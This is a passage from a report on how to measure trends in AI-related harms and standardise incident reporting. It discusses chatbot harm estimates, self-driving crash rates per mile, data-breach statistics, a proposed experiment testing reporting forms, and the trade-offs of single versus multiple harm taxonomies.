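The apparent fall in harm per conversation therefore depends on assuming that every other company improved as much as OpenAI says it did. If the other chatbots had about 40% of the users and hadn't improved at all, the harmful share in 2025 would have been about 44% instead of 33%, which is still lower than the 60% in 2024. The 60% is probably too high for ordinary conversations because OpenAI tested its models on challenging ones. Mengesha and colleagues argue that such errors matter less for trends, since a bias that stays the same in both years largely cancels out. A bias that changes between the years, such as growing press interest, would still distort the trend.

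They label the case "mitigating" with a probability of 58.6%, against 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". These probabilities depend on their rough judgement of how far off each estimate might be. "Mitigating" also sounds too reassuring when the estimated number of harmful responses rose by 1.6 million, and they warn readers always to look at the totals too.

### What compulsory reports add

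The same method works better for self-driving cars, for which there is better data. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes. It defines these precisely, as crashes where the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and there was a specified result, such as a hospital stay or a deployed airbag. The number recorded almost doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

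The number of crashes comes from compulsory reports, but companies did not have to report miles driven. To estimate the miles for 2025, Mengesha and colleagues combined an industry association's estimates with milestones that Waymo, the largest operator, had posted on social media. For Waymo's share of all self-driving miles, they averaged two estimates, 49% and 68%. The lower share alone would give 4.4 crashes per million miles, and the higher would give 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion holds, but the range is wide for a figure that every operator could calculate exactly. A standard for reporting harms would be much more useful if it also required companies to report how much their systems are used.

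Without either kind of data, the method may not produce an answer. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether cyberattacks that used AI were causing more data breaches at large financial companies. Verizon's annual reports showed breaches at these companies falling from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects changes in which organisations gave Verizon data. None of the sources recorded whether the attackers had used AI, so the case was "unclassifiable". Adding a question about AI use to an incident form could fix part of this, but attackers don't report their failed attempts, so the exposure would remain unknown.

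### Testing whether a standard helps

None of these studies compares AI harm reports from before and after a standard, or reports written with and without one. They show that comparison is difficult now, but not how much a standard would help. Even the figures for self-driving cars don't provide such a comparison, because they cover only years when the reporting rule already applied.

A direct test could use several hundred incidents for which investigators have the full story, including the conversation and the medical record. The organisers would randomly assign hospital and company staff to describe each case either on a standard form, such as the OECD's, or in their usual way. Separate teams would then label the type and severity of harm from the reports alone. If the form works, the teams should agree more often about the cases described on it. The organisers would also need to check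 the labels against the full story, because a badly worded form could lead the teams to agree on the wrong label.

The same experiment could test the other two parts of comparability. The organisers could include several reports of one event, such as one from a patient and one from a hospital, and see whether editors recognise them as duplicates. They could also give two teams the same SORT question and compare their counts.

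Serious cases should make up a far larger share of the sample than they do in real life. If only a tenth of the cases were serious, the organisers would need roughly 1,600 reports in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in kappa from 0.33 to 0.50. If half were serious, about 450 in each group would be enough.

A cheaper study could use a standard that organisations are already adopting, such as the ETSI standard based on Bieringer and colleagues' taxonomy. Coders who don't know the dates would label incident reports from before and after one organisation adopted the standard. For comparison, they would also label reports from the same periods at an organisation that hadn't adopted it.

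### One taxonomy or several

Agarwal and Nene recommend standard taxonomies of incidents and harms, with common fields for every database. They argue that nobody can compare sectors or countries, or follow a trend, while each database sorts its cases differently. The school incident near Baltimore supports their argument because one team can file it under autonomy and another under psychological harm, so a difference between their totals may reflect only how they classify incidents.

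The case for having several taxonomies is that people need different things from them. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk in banks, government, universities and elsewhere, and found that they thought about harm in ways that varied as much as their jobs. A security team needs to know how an attacker got in, but this is irrelevant when a chatbot gives the wrong dose and no attacker was involved.

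A single list would also have gaps. Rowe and colleagues built a taxonomy entirely from Reddit users' complaints and compared it with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Their taxonomy fully covered 13 subdomains, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including AI welfare and the concentration of power. The MIT list, in turn, lacked specific categories for unfair pay algorithms in gig work and for the grief some users feel when a company withdraws an AI companion. Expert committees would probably take years to add such categories.

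Researchers can sometimes translate between taxonomies afterwards. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to apply the same categories to the risks that developers mention in model cards, the risks that researchers write about and the harms in the AI Incident Database. They found, for example, that developers and researchers both said little about fraud and manipulation, which are common in the incident records. When they tested GPT-4o on risks that people had already classified into seven categories, it chose the same category 83% of the time. That is accurate enough to reveal a large gap like the one for fraud and manipulation, but a change of a few percentage points from year to year could easily come from labelling errors.

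An incident record can be translated from one taxonomy to another only if it contains enough facts. Jiao and colleagues couldn't assign a category of individual harm to 112 of their 1,331 cases because the available reports had too little detail, and a different taxonomy wouldn't have helped. Standardising which facts reports include is therefore a higher priority than standardising the categories.

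There is still a good argument for every database using the same short list of broad categories for its published totals. Specialists could subdivide those categories without changing their boundaries. Jiao and colleagues did much the same when they added types of harm specific to children, such as sexualisation and dependency on a chatbot, mostly within broad categories taken from general taxonomies. A child protection agency could count the narrow types, and a national statistics office could add them up and compare the totals with those for adults.
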